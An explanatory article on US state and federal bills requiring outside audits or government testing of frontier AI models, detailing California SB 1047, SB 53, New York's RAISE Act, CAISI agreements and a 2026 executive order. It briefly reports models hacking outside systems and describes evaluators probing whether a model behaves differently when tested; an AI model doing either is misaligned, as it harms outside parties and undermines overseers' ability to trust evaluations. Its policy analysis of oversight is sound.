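# US Bills Requiring Outside Evaluation of Frontier AI Models

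## Outside evaluation of frontier models and the voluntary arrangements the bills would replace

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and a handful of companies build them. Since 2024, legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the US Congress have written bills that would require those companies to give private auditors or government scientists, depending on the bill, access to their models, records or staff. California's governor vetoed the earliest of these bills, SB 1047, in 2024. California and New York later enacted narrower laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, without the audits their sponsors had first proposed. Illinois became the first state to require audits when SB 315 became law in July 2026. Apart from that law, outside evaluation of frontier models in the United States depends on agreements that developers enter voluntarily.

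### Frontier models and who controls access to them

Most of these bills define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Legislators use this count as a stand-in for capability, partly because a developer can work it out from its own records before anyone has tested the model. The heavier duties usually fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that also exceeds a size threshold, most often based on revenue.

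Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the model. Most leading US developers keep them on servers they control. Customers send questions to those servers and get answers back, so anyone can test the finished product from the outside. Customers never see the weights, or the filters and hidden instructions around the model, and the company can log their questions or close their accounts. An outsider needs the developer's consent, or a law that compels access, to examine an unreleased model, a version without filters, or the company's own test results.

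Developers have a legitimate reason to restrict access, since anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. A company that publishes its weights gives up control over who can copy them, but its internal records stay private.

### What a statute can compel

A developer might publish a frontier AI framework, its own rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. In it, the company might promise to test whether every new model can help with chemical weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above a set threshold.

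In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether the company ran the test and acted on the score. As in a financial audit, the auditor reads records, interviews staff and compares the company's conduct with the written rule, which takes little knowledge of chemistry. The weakness is that the company wrote the rule, so a developer that sets a lenient threshold can pass every year.

In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges the rule itself, including whether the test is a good one and whether the threshold is low enough to keep people safe, regardless of what the framework says. The public presumably cares more about this question, but it is much harder to answer because there is no settled standard for how safe a frontier model must be. Two competent assessors could disagree, and a company facing a fine would have a strong reason to contest the finding.

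Government testing bypasses the framework. Officials, or scientists working for them, run their own tests on the model and record what it can do, so the results don't depend on the company's account of itself. But officials learn little about the company's practices, such as whether it monitors its systems after release or how it handles an employee's warning. The government also needs staff, computers and secure rooms to run the tests.

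### The ladder of access

How much an evaluator can learn depends on how much access the developer grants. Access ranges in rough steps from public documents to the model's weights, and an evaluator can learn different things about the chemical weapons promise at each step.

Outsiders who have only public documents can read what a company promised and whatever scores it chose to publish. They can tell if a framework contains no threshold or if a model was released without the promised report, but they can't tell whether the scores are true.

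Internal records and interviews show when a test ran, who graded it and whether anyone objected to the release. This information can be important. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Readers could not have relied on OpenAI's published documents to learn this.

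Evaluators who can use a model can ask it their own questions. DualChem, for example, is a set of 600 realistic chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, developed it with the federal government's testing center and ran it on roughly 30 frontier models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. Even when a model classed a question as potentially dual-use, it answered in most cases. A developer's documents would show this only if the developer had tested for it.

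When a model declines to answer in ordinary use, an evaluator can't tell whether it is unable to answer or its safeguards blocked the answer. Testing a version with the safeguards reduced or removed resolves this. The evaluator can then measure what the model would provide to someone who had bypassed the safeguards, and estimate how much the safeguards contribute by comparing the two versions.

Evaluators who have the model's weights can also run it on their own machines, where the developer sees neither the questions nor the answers. They can retrain it on chemistry papers to test whether a thief could restore a suppressed skill, and they can inspect its internal workings for signs that it behaves differently when tested. Giving them the weights creates a second copy of the model that someone has to guard. How much access a sound audit requires is itself a research question.

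### CAISI's testing agreements

The US government's main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name is in keeping with a September order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" in federal use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

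CAISI cannot require developers to hand over models, so it relies on agreements with them. It signed the first with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements provide for testing before and after release, in classified settings where necessary, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. By the time of that announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers "frequently" supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

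This is deep access for a body that cannot require it, and it is the best evidence for the voluntary approach. Companies do hand over unguarded, unreleased models when they trust the recipient and see some benefit in the results. But they do so "frequently", not always, and any product changes that follow are also voluntary.

The center itself was in worse shape by the autumn. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A director hired in April lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff now report informally to a White House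 office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the center more money and standing. These problems arose within the government, so a law compelling developers to cooperate would not by itself fix them.

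### The June executive order and the September accord

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a second channel for government testing. The White House had called off a signing ceremony in May over fears for American competitiveness, and the final version cut the proposed review window from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

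*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) concerns cyber capabilities. Agencies must build a classified process for measuring them, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The threshold is not public, whereas most of the bills use a stated threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", outside organizations with early access. The order sets no minimum period. It also does not define access, and it does not mention removed safeguards, weights or internal records. NIST, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role.

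The same section of the order rules out its use as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That restrains agencies acting under the order but doesn't stop Congress from creating such a requirement by statute.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had finalized the voluntary framework by early August. Five weeks later, the White House still had not released the document, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Secrecy is harder to justify for the terms on which companies take part than for the test questions, which anyone who had them could use to train a model to pass.

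The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, and that nobody outside has the position or the expertise to catch its mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as assessors, with the agencies still making the final decision. Those centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on fees from the developers whose models they would judge. The extra step would take money and time, and the whole window is at most 30 days.

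The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, deals with private evaluation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models in training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The external auditor is to assess whether the controls are working. Read literally, this task is closer to an adequacy assessment than to a compliance audit, because a company can follow all its procedures and still have controls that fail.

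The accord creates no regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding", but as of early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks, by Basu's account, treated the matter as more or less settled.

### Private evaluators and what a developer may still refuse

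Developers also hire outside evaluators themselves. The developer chooses the evaluator and can negotiate what the evaluator sees, for how long, and how much of the result becomes public. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims for AI still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select. That claim leaves out CAISI's work, but it is close to accurate for members of the public, who can no longer read new CAISI reports.

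No federal statute requires a developer to admit an outside evaluator, so developers have wide latitude to refuse. A developer can decline to ask the NSA whether its model is covered, or hand the model over for three days instead of 30. It can leave the safeguards on, withhold the weights and internal records, and release the model regardless of CAISI's findings. A developer that refuses may well lose goodwill in Washington, and perhaps some government business, but the testing arrangements themselves carry no penalty.

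### Five questions to put to each bill

The most useful points for comparing the bills include which developers they cover, who evaluates those developers, and what level of access the evaluator gets. Coverage depends on the computing threshold and the size test. The evaluator may be an auditor the developer chooses, a government agency, or an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that government licenses or approves to assess developers.

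The fourth question is how to protect secrets. Bills deal with it through confidentiality duties and redaction, the removal of secret or dangerous material from a report before others read it. Evaluators also have secrets to protect. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that a trustworthy test must use material the models have never seen, so a developer that keeps a copy of the questions can make the next round of testing unreliable. The last question is what penalty a developer faces for refusing. A bill with generous access terms and a trivial fine may achieve less than one with modest access terms and a serious penalty.

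### How a bill becomes law

A legislator introduces a bill, committees amend it or let it die, and both chambers must pass the same text. It then goes to the governor or, for a bill in Congress, the president, who may sign or veto it. Legislators can override a veto by a two-thirds vote of each chamber in Congress, California and New York, or three-fifths in Illinois, though they rarely succeed. Bills in Congress lapse at the end of each two-year term, and the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

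Before introducing a bill, members of Congress sometimes circulate a discussion draft, which has no bill number or legal standing, to find out who objects and to what. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily preempt, or override, certain state AI laws.

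## California SB 1047: an annual audit requirement, vetoed in 2024

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety rules, test their models and hire an outside auditor every year. The Assembly passed the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), on August 28, 2024, and the Senate passed it a day later. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, so the audit requirement never took effect. The requirement was broader than it first appears, and its enforcement was much weaker.

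### Covered models

Until 2027, the bill would have counted a model as a "covered model" if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing when training began. The developer could estimate the cost itself, as long as the estimate was reasonable. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model, meaning training it further on new data, would also have counted if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill had no revenue threshold, so a startup that spent as much on computing as Google would have had the same duties.

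The bill covered a model only if it met both the computing and cost tests, so the effect of the computing test depended on the price of computing. At $1 for every 10^18 operations, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $100 million. If the market price fell to 50 cents, the same run would cost $50 million, and a developer could use twice as much computing before the bill applied. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency was to update the computing threshold every year, but it could not change the $100 million floor, which was adjusted only for inflation.

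The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing, acknowledged that legislators might have to revisit the floor if cheaper models proved dangerous. By its estimate, the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of the computing threshold, so the bill targeted models that did not yet exist.

### What the developer had to do

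The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", its version of catastrophic risk. This covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused either by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition also included other harms of comparable severity.

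Before training a covered model, the developer had to secure it against theft and tampering, build the ability to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a frontier AI framework, which the bill called a "safety and security protocol". Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Afterwards, it had to send the Attorney General a report within 72 hours of learning of any safety incident, and a yearly statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior.

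Two of the requirements would have helped an auditor. The framework had to state its rules objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell readily whether the company had followed them. The company also had to keep records of its tests that would let a third party repeat them.

### The audit clause, section 22603(e)

From January 1, 2026, the bill would have required every developer of a covered model to retain a third-party auditor once a year. The developer would have chosen the auditor and presumably paid for the audit. The auditor would have had to follow "best practices for auditors" and perform an "independent" audit. The clause did not define independence, require a license or experience with AI, or bar an auditor from owning the developer's shares or selling it other services.

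The audit would have covered compliance with all of section 22603, which contained most of the developer's duties, including the duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. The auditor would therefore have had to check whether the developer kept its own promises and, to some extent, whether its precautions were adequate. For example, a developer with a lenient threshold in its chemical weapons tests could pass an audit that only checked whether it followed its own rules. Under SB 1047, a threshold that let dangerous models through could itself have breached the duty of reasonable care.

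The bill listed considerations that could have helped an auditor make that judgment. They were meant for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and included the quality of its framework, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the frameworks of developers of similarly powerful models. But an auditor working for one company would have seen only the redacted frameworks of its rivals.

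The audit clause entitled the auditor to "unredacted materials as necessary", which surely included the full framework, the test records and relevant internal reports. It did not mention interviews with staff, use of the model, versions with the safeguards removed, or model weights. An auditor could therefore have read the chemical weapons scores and the procedure behind them, but would have had no clear right to rerun the test. The auditor might have argued that using the model was "necessary" to check whether the developer had taken reasonable care. If the developer disagreed, the bill provided no way to settle the dispute outside court.

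The clause also did not tie the audit to a model's release, so a developer could release a new model in February and wait until November to let in that year's auditor.

The auditor's report had to contain:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply;
- any instances of noncompliance, with recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority;
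- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The developer did not have to adopt the recommendations, as Anthropic (2024) observed in a letter to Newsom that August.

Under the bill, the developer then had to publish a redacted copy of the report and send that copy to the Attorney General. The developer could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets, or information that state or federal law made confidential. The Attorney General could demand the unredacted report, and the bill exempted the Attorney General's copies from the state's public records law. The developer had to keep the unredacted report for as long as the model was available, plus five years.

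This was a sensible way to protect secrets, but the Attorney General received the full report only on request, and so needed a reason to ask. The bill's whistleblower provisions might have provided one. They protected contractors who assessed the risk of critical harm, arguably including the auditor, and forbade developers to stop them from taking evidence of violations to the Attorney General.

### State rules for auditors and the Board of Frontier Models

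The Government Operations Agency was to fill in much of what the clause left open. It would have had to issue binding audit requirements by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, to ensure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of the process. The agency had to consult academics, industry, government bodies and the open-source community, and its rules had to be consistent with guidance from NIST and the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI.

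No rule could take effect without the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would appoint five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety, and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would choose two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee would choose the other two. Nobody with a financial interest in a company the board regulated could serve. That would presumably have kept most employees of the large developers out of the industry seat, since they tend to hold company stock.

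Audits were to begin a year before the rules for them were due, so the first auditors might have had only "best practices" to follow, in a field that had hardly any. The audit clause also mistakenly cited subdivision (d) of the agency's section, which dealt with computing thresholds, instead of (e), which covered the audit rules. A court would probably have read the clause as intended.

### Penalties for developers and auditors

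Only the Attorney General could sue under the bill's penalty section. The largest penalty was a percentage of the cost of the computing used to train the model, at average market prices at the time of training. The ceiling was 10% for a first violation and 30% for any later one. But the percentage penalty applied only to a violation, on or after January 1, 2026, that did one of the following:

- caused death or bodily harm to another person;
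- caused harm to property;
- caused theft or misappropriation of property;
- constituted an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the threshold for coverage, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million for a first qualifying violation and $30 million for a later one. These limits were based on the cost of compute, excluding salaries and data.

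A developer that turned its auditor away would clearly have violated section 22603. But the refusal alone would not ordinarily have injured anyone, damaged anything, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so the percentage penalty would not have applied. If the developer kept the auditor out to hide a model that was already helping someone attack the power grid, the Attorney General could have argued that the refusal was part of the threat, but releasing the model would have been the more obvious violation to charge.

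If a developer had only refused to let the auditor in, the practical remedy would have been an injunction ordering it to do so, along with the state's legal fees. The bill also allowed damages and any other relief a court thought appropriate, though it is hard to see what damage a refusal alone would do. A developer that defied the injunction would have been in contempt of court, while one that obeyed would have lost some time and money and still had to undergo the required audit.

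Auditors would have faced separate fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $100,000 for any later one, capped at $10 million in total for related violations. The state could have fined auditors who broke the audit clause or its rules intentionally or with reckless disregard, and would not have had to show any harm. It could therefore have fined an auditor for signing a reckless report in circumstances where it could not have fined a developer for refusing to admit any auditor.

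This provision has drafting problems. Read literally, the $50,000 figure covers only violations of the section on operators of computing clusters, so the penalty for an auditor's first offense is unclear. The provision also singles out auditors who violate paragraph (6) of the audit clause, which requires the developer to publish the report. The drafters probably meant paragraph (7), which forbids auditors from knowingly making misrepresentations. A dishonest auditor would still have been liable, because a knowing misrepresentation is an intentional violation.

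### How the audit clause changed

In early June 2024, after the Senate had first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, the bill still did not require outside audits. It directed developers to conduct audits, using third parties "as appropriate", and directed a proposed state office, the Frontier Model Division, to create an optional accreditation scheme for auditors. Developers could also avoid most duties by certifying, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce called this exemption a catch-22, since developers cannot test a model before training it.

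The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption in June and made audits mandatory. From January 1, 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before it could use a covered model or make it available. This was the strictest version of the audit requirement, because a developer that refused an audit could not have lawfully sold its product, regardless of the size of the fine.

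CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) collects the bill's successive versions with the changes marked. The next version replaced the certificate with a yearly audit, still starting in 2028, and no longer required an auditor's approval to release a model. A developer that refused an audit could still be penalized, because the percentage penalty applied to any violation from 2026 onward, whether or not it caused harm. For a $100 million model, the penalty could have reached $10 million. But courts could issue orders only when a model had already done harm or posed an imminent threat.

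The August amendments swapped these conditions. The Attorney General could now seek an injunction for any violation, but could collect the percentage penalty only where there was harm or an imminent threat, so refusing an audit would no longer draw that fine by itself. The amendments also brought the first audits forward from 2028 to 2026, gave auditors the right to unredacted materials, and required developers to publish the audit reports. They abolished the Frontier Model Division and moved its rule-writing to the Government Operations Agency.

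Anthropic had pressed for something close to this. In an earlier letter offering support if legislators amended the bill, it objected to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning penalties before anything has gone wrong. It judged the August text to be about halfway between its own proposal and the original. A reasonable argument for the change is that when nobody yet agrees on good safety practice, an official who can fine a company for departing from guidance may lock in the wrong practice. That argument is much weaker when a company refuses to admit an auditor, because identifying a refusal takes no scientific judgment. The drafters could have kept a fine for refusal alone.

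### Who supported and opposed the bill

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The committee's list of supporters also includes small AI companies, research groups and the state council of the Service Employees International Union. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters* names the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as backers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, offered to support the bill if legislators amended it.

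Most of the technology industry opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed it in committee. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged a veto, saying the requirements were premature and duplicated federal work. Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, according to ThePrint, and Meta warned that the bill could make the state unfavorable for AI development.

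Anthropic's letter of August 21 was the most favorable from a large developer and the most specific about audits. The company concluded that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. On audits, it worried about combining vague duties with binding state rules. Auditors would have to measure compliance with a standard of "reasonable care" under requirements the agency had yet to write. Anthropic argued that this could produce clear standards and a working audit profession if done well, but could draw audits away from the core safety questions if done badly. It did not object to outside auditors in principle, and listed them among the ways to keep regulation adaptable.

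OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on the same day, without mentioning audits. It argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks belong with federal agencies, which have the expertise, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). That is nearly right, but OpenAI did object to enforcement by the Attorney General and the new board because they are state bodies, regardless of their powers.

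The criticism most relevant to the audit requirement came from Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. In an August 7 letter (House Science Committee, 2024), she argued that AI safety science was in its infancy and that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations behind the bill were badly underdeveloped. If she was right, auditors would have had little to measure developers against.

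Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) answered that NIST had just issued detailed draft guidance on the misuse of such models, and that leading developers had already committed to similar testing at a summit in Seoul. He added that legislators who waited for complete standards would never pass anything. Both sides had a point. Draft guidance lists things a careful developer does, and an auditor can check a company against that list. But it does not establish how much risk is too much, and SB 1047's reasonable-care duty also required that judgment.

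Wiener also answered objections that OpenAI would raise ten days later. He said Congress had passed almost no major technology legislation in decades, so leaving the issue to federal law would in practice mean having no law. He also pointed out that the bill applied to companies doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving its offices.

Lofgren remained unconvinced after the August amendments. In an August 19 letter to the Assembly's speaker, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) still found no sound evidentiary basis for the bill's core, but they praised the new public reporting requirements, which presumably included the published audit reports.

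### The veto

Newsom (2024) made two main objections in his veto message. He wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where and how people used a model, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The California Chamber of Commerce had similarly complained in June that the bill regulated the technology and not its high-risk uses.

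Wiener defended the threshold by arguing that the largest models have the greatest potential for both benefit and harm. The bill's supporters could also point to the yearly update of the computing threshold, but that only partly answers the first objection, because the $100 million floor would still have excluded a cheap but dangerous model. Covering smaller models would have meant audits for many more companies, which most opponents did not want.

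The second objection makes sense for harms such as biased hiring decisions, which depend on how someone uses a system. It is weaker for harms involving weapons, because a general-purpose chatbot could give dangerous instructions even in an ordinary setting.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, and accepted that California might have to act alone. But he asked for a law based on "empirical evidence and science". Audit reports published every year would have been one source of such evidence, which he did not consider in the message.

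Newsom's veto message does not mention audits. Its summary of the bill names the Board of Frontier Models but includes no objection to the board's power over audit rules. Newsom may have had unstated objections to audits, since a veto message can leave out private reasons and his demand for evidence resembles Lofgren's complaint about immature evaluations. But OpenAI opposed the bill without raising audits, and Anthropic, which did raise them, still leaned toward the bill. On this record, the audit requirement failed with the rest of the bill and was not a stated reason for the veto.

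The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, said that Newsom had forfeited the country's "most promising opportunity" to put guardrails on AI development (*Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support*, 2024). The California Chamber of Commerce thanked the governor and looked ahead to new standards in 2025 (CalChamber, 2024).

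On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts in the field to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The Legislature did not override the veto, and a year later Newsom signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, which did not require audits.

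## California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: enacted without the audits first proposed

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act that December. Earlier versions of both bills included a yearly outside audit, but the final laws do not. The largest developers must instead publish their own frontier AI frameworks and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing their models.

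### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. In June 2025 the group published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The report endorsed no bill, but it argued for outside assessment, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted that argument at length in a July analysis of SB 53.

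The working group argued that transparency is limited because a developer can disclose only what it knows. It wrote that developers alone are "simply inadequate" at understanding the risks of a technology this new. It wanted assessments from people outside the companies and their contractors, and gave three reasons. Thousands of people are willing to look for flaws, far more than any company employs. They come from more varied backgrounds, so they may notice problems a developer's staff would miss. They also have no "commercial and contractual entanglement" with the developer.

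The group cited the energy industry, whose internal studies had predicted lasting harm from its products. It argued that independent assessment could have given policymakers that evidence in time to use it. It added that developers could benefit too, because a company that can show verified compliance with good practice may face less liability in court.

The report also recorded doubts from people who commented on a draft in March 2025. They said the field of outside evaluators was immature, standards were lacking, and evaluators had difficulty getting access to models.

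This is an argument for having many independent people examine models, which differs considerably from a yearly audit by a firm that the developer selects and pays. The working group reasoned that this kind of contractual tie weakens independence. Legislators who cited the report in favor of audits therefore adopted only part of its advice.

### The audit clause of July 2025

SB 53 had no audit requirement when it reached the committee in July 2025. Wiener, who wrote the bill, agreed to add one. The amended bill would have required large developers to retain an independent auditor at least once a year, starting January 1, 2030. At that stage, the bill defined a large developer as a company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had annual revenue above $100 million.

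The auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol over the past year, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to check. The second requirement was useful because it covered vague promises. If a developer had promised only to take "appropriate" steps against chemical weapons, the auditor could not have found a violation but would have had to report that the promise was too unclear to check.

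This was a compliance audit and did not include SB 1047's additional question of whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The explanation by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described auditors as evaluating whether developers use appropriate methods to reduce catastrophic risk, but the clause the committee drafted did not give auditors that task.

The developer had to provide everything it had produced to comply with the act and "any other materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. That would have covered test records and internal reports. As with SB 1047, it is unclear whether "materials" included use of the model itself. Unlike SB 1047, the clause set a minimum level of competence for the auditor, requiring it to have at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and one with technical expertise in model safety.

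The public would have learned much less under the July text than under SB 1047, which required developers to publish a redacted copy of the audit report. The developer would have kept the full report for five years, and the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary, exempt from the public records law, within 30 days. The Attorney General would have published only anonymized, combined information from the summaries. Because the bill covered only a handful of companies, that information could not have revealed much about any of them.

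A developer that refused to admit the auditor would normally have faced a fine of at most $100,000, which is 0.1% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered. Penalties depended on whether the violation was knowing and whether it created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A refusal is plainly knowing, but it would rarely create such a risk by itself. The penalty section listed only fines and gave courts no express power to order a developer to admit the auditor. Auditors who broke the rules faced fines of up to $10,000.

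The committee defended the requirement by comparing developers who assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. It accepted that the auditing market was underdeveloped and chose 2030 to give the market time to grow. It also argued that government should help create useful markets where ordinary demand does not, and that the future requirement would give firms a reason to train auditors.

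### The September amendments

The audit clause lasted less than two months. By September 5, 2025, amendments had removed it, and in an analysis for a September 11 hearing the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) gave the reason for the whole package in a phrase: "to address opposition concerns". The same round of changes also:

- raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million;
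- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- took away the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covers, leaving the Department of Technology to make yearly recommendations to the Legislature;
- replaced public reports on the risks of models that developers use internally with confidential summaries for the state's Office of Emergency Services;
- exempted false or misleading statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances;
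- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

The last change affected outside evaluators. The July text protected contractors who assess catastrophic risk and barred developers from using contracts to stop them from taking evidence of danger or violations to the Attorney General. The committee noted that, after the amendments, the bill's whistleblower provisions did not protect auditors or red-teamers (testers who try to make a model misbehave).

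The main trade groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association) thanked Wiener for the amendments but still opposed the bill unless it changed further. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also objected to the revenue test, quoting the working group's warning that small companies can build risky models.

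Anthropic supported the amended bill. In a letter the committee quoted, it praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" it saw in SB 1047. It said the bill would formalize what it and several competitors already did, and would keep competition from pushing them to disclose less. Anthropic said this put the working group's principle of "trust but verify" into practice, but in July the committee had used the same principle to argue for audits. The committee's reading is more natural, because publishing a document doesn't verify it.

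### What SB 53 requires as enacted

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as one whose revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Two of its provisions concern outside evaluators.

First, a large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes, among other things, its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well its safeguards work. Second, when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

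The July text would have required much more disclosure on the second point. The developer would have had to disclose how long outside evaluators had the model before release, how much access they had, and whether they were independent. It would also have had to disclose any limits it placed on the assessment or on what the evaluators could tell the public or the government. Those details let a reader tell a serious evaluation from a token one. The September text therefore weakened the disclosure requirement as well as dropping the audit.

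Developers may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, from a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, report a safety incident, or follow its own framework. The penalty for not following a framework makes promises of outside evaluation enforceable. For example, a company breaks the law if its framework says an outside laboratory will test every new model for chemical weapons skills and it skips the test. But the company can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because broken promises can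 be penalized, a cautious lawyer would probably advise the company to make few of them.

### The RAISE Act's early prints

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act (A.6453 in the Assembly and S.6953 in the Senate). The first Assembly version, available on the New York State Senate's website, took its audit clause almost word for word from SB 1047.

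The New York bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. Its provisions on the yearly audit, the auditor's access to unredacted materials, and the report's contents and publication all followed the California bill.

The audit would have covered compliance with the act's main section, which required "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk of critical harm and banned the release of a model that would create such a risk. As under SB 1047, the auditor would therefore have partly assessed whether the safeguards were adequate. The audit duty would have begun when the act took effect, 90 days after becoming law, for any developer that already qualified, while California's July text allowed more than four years.

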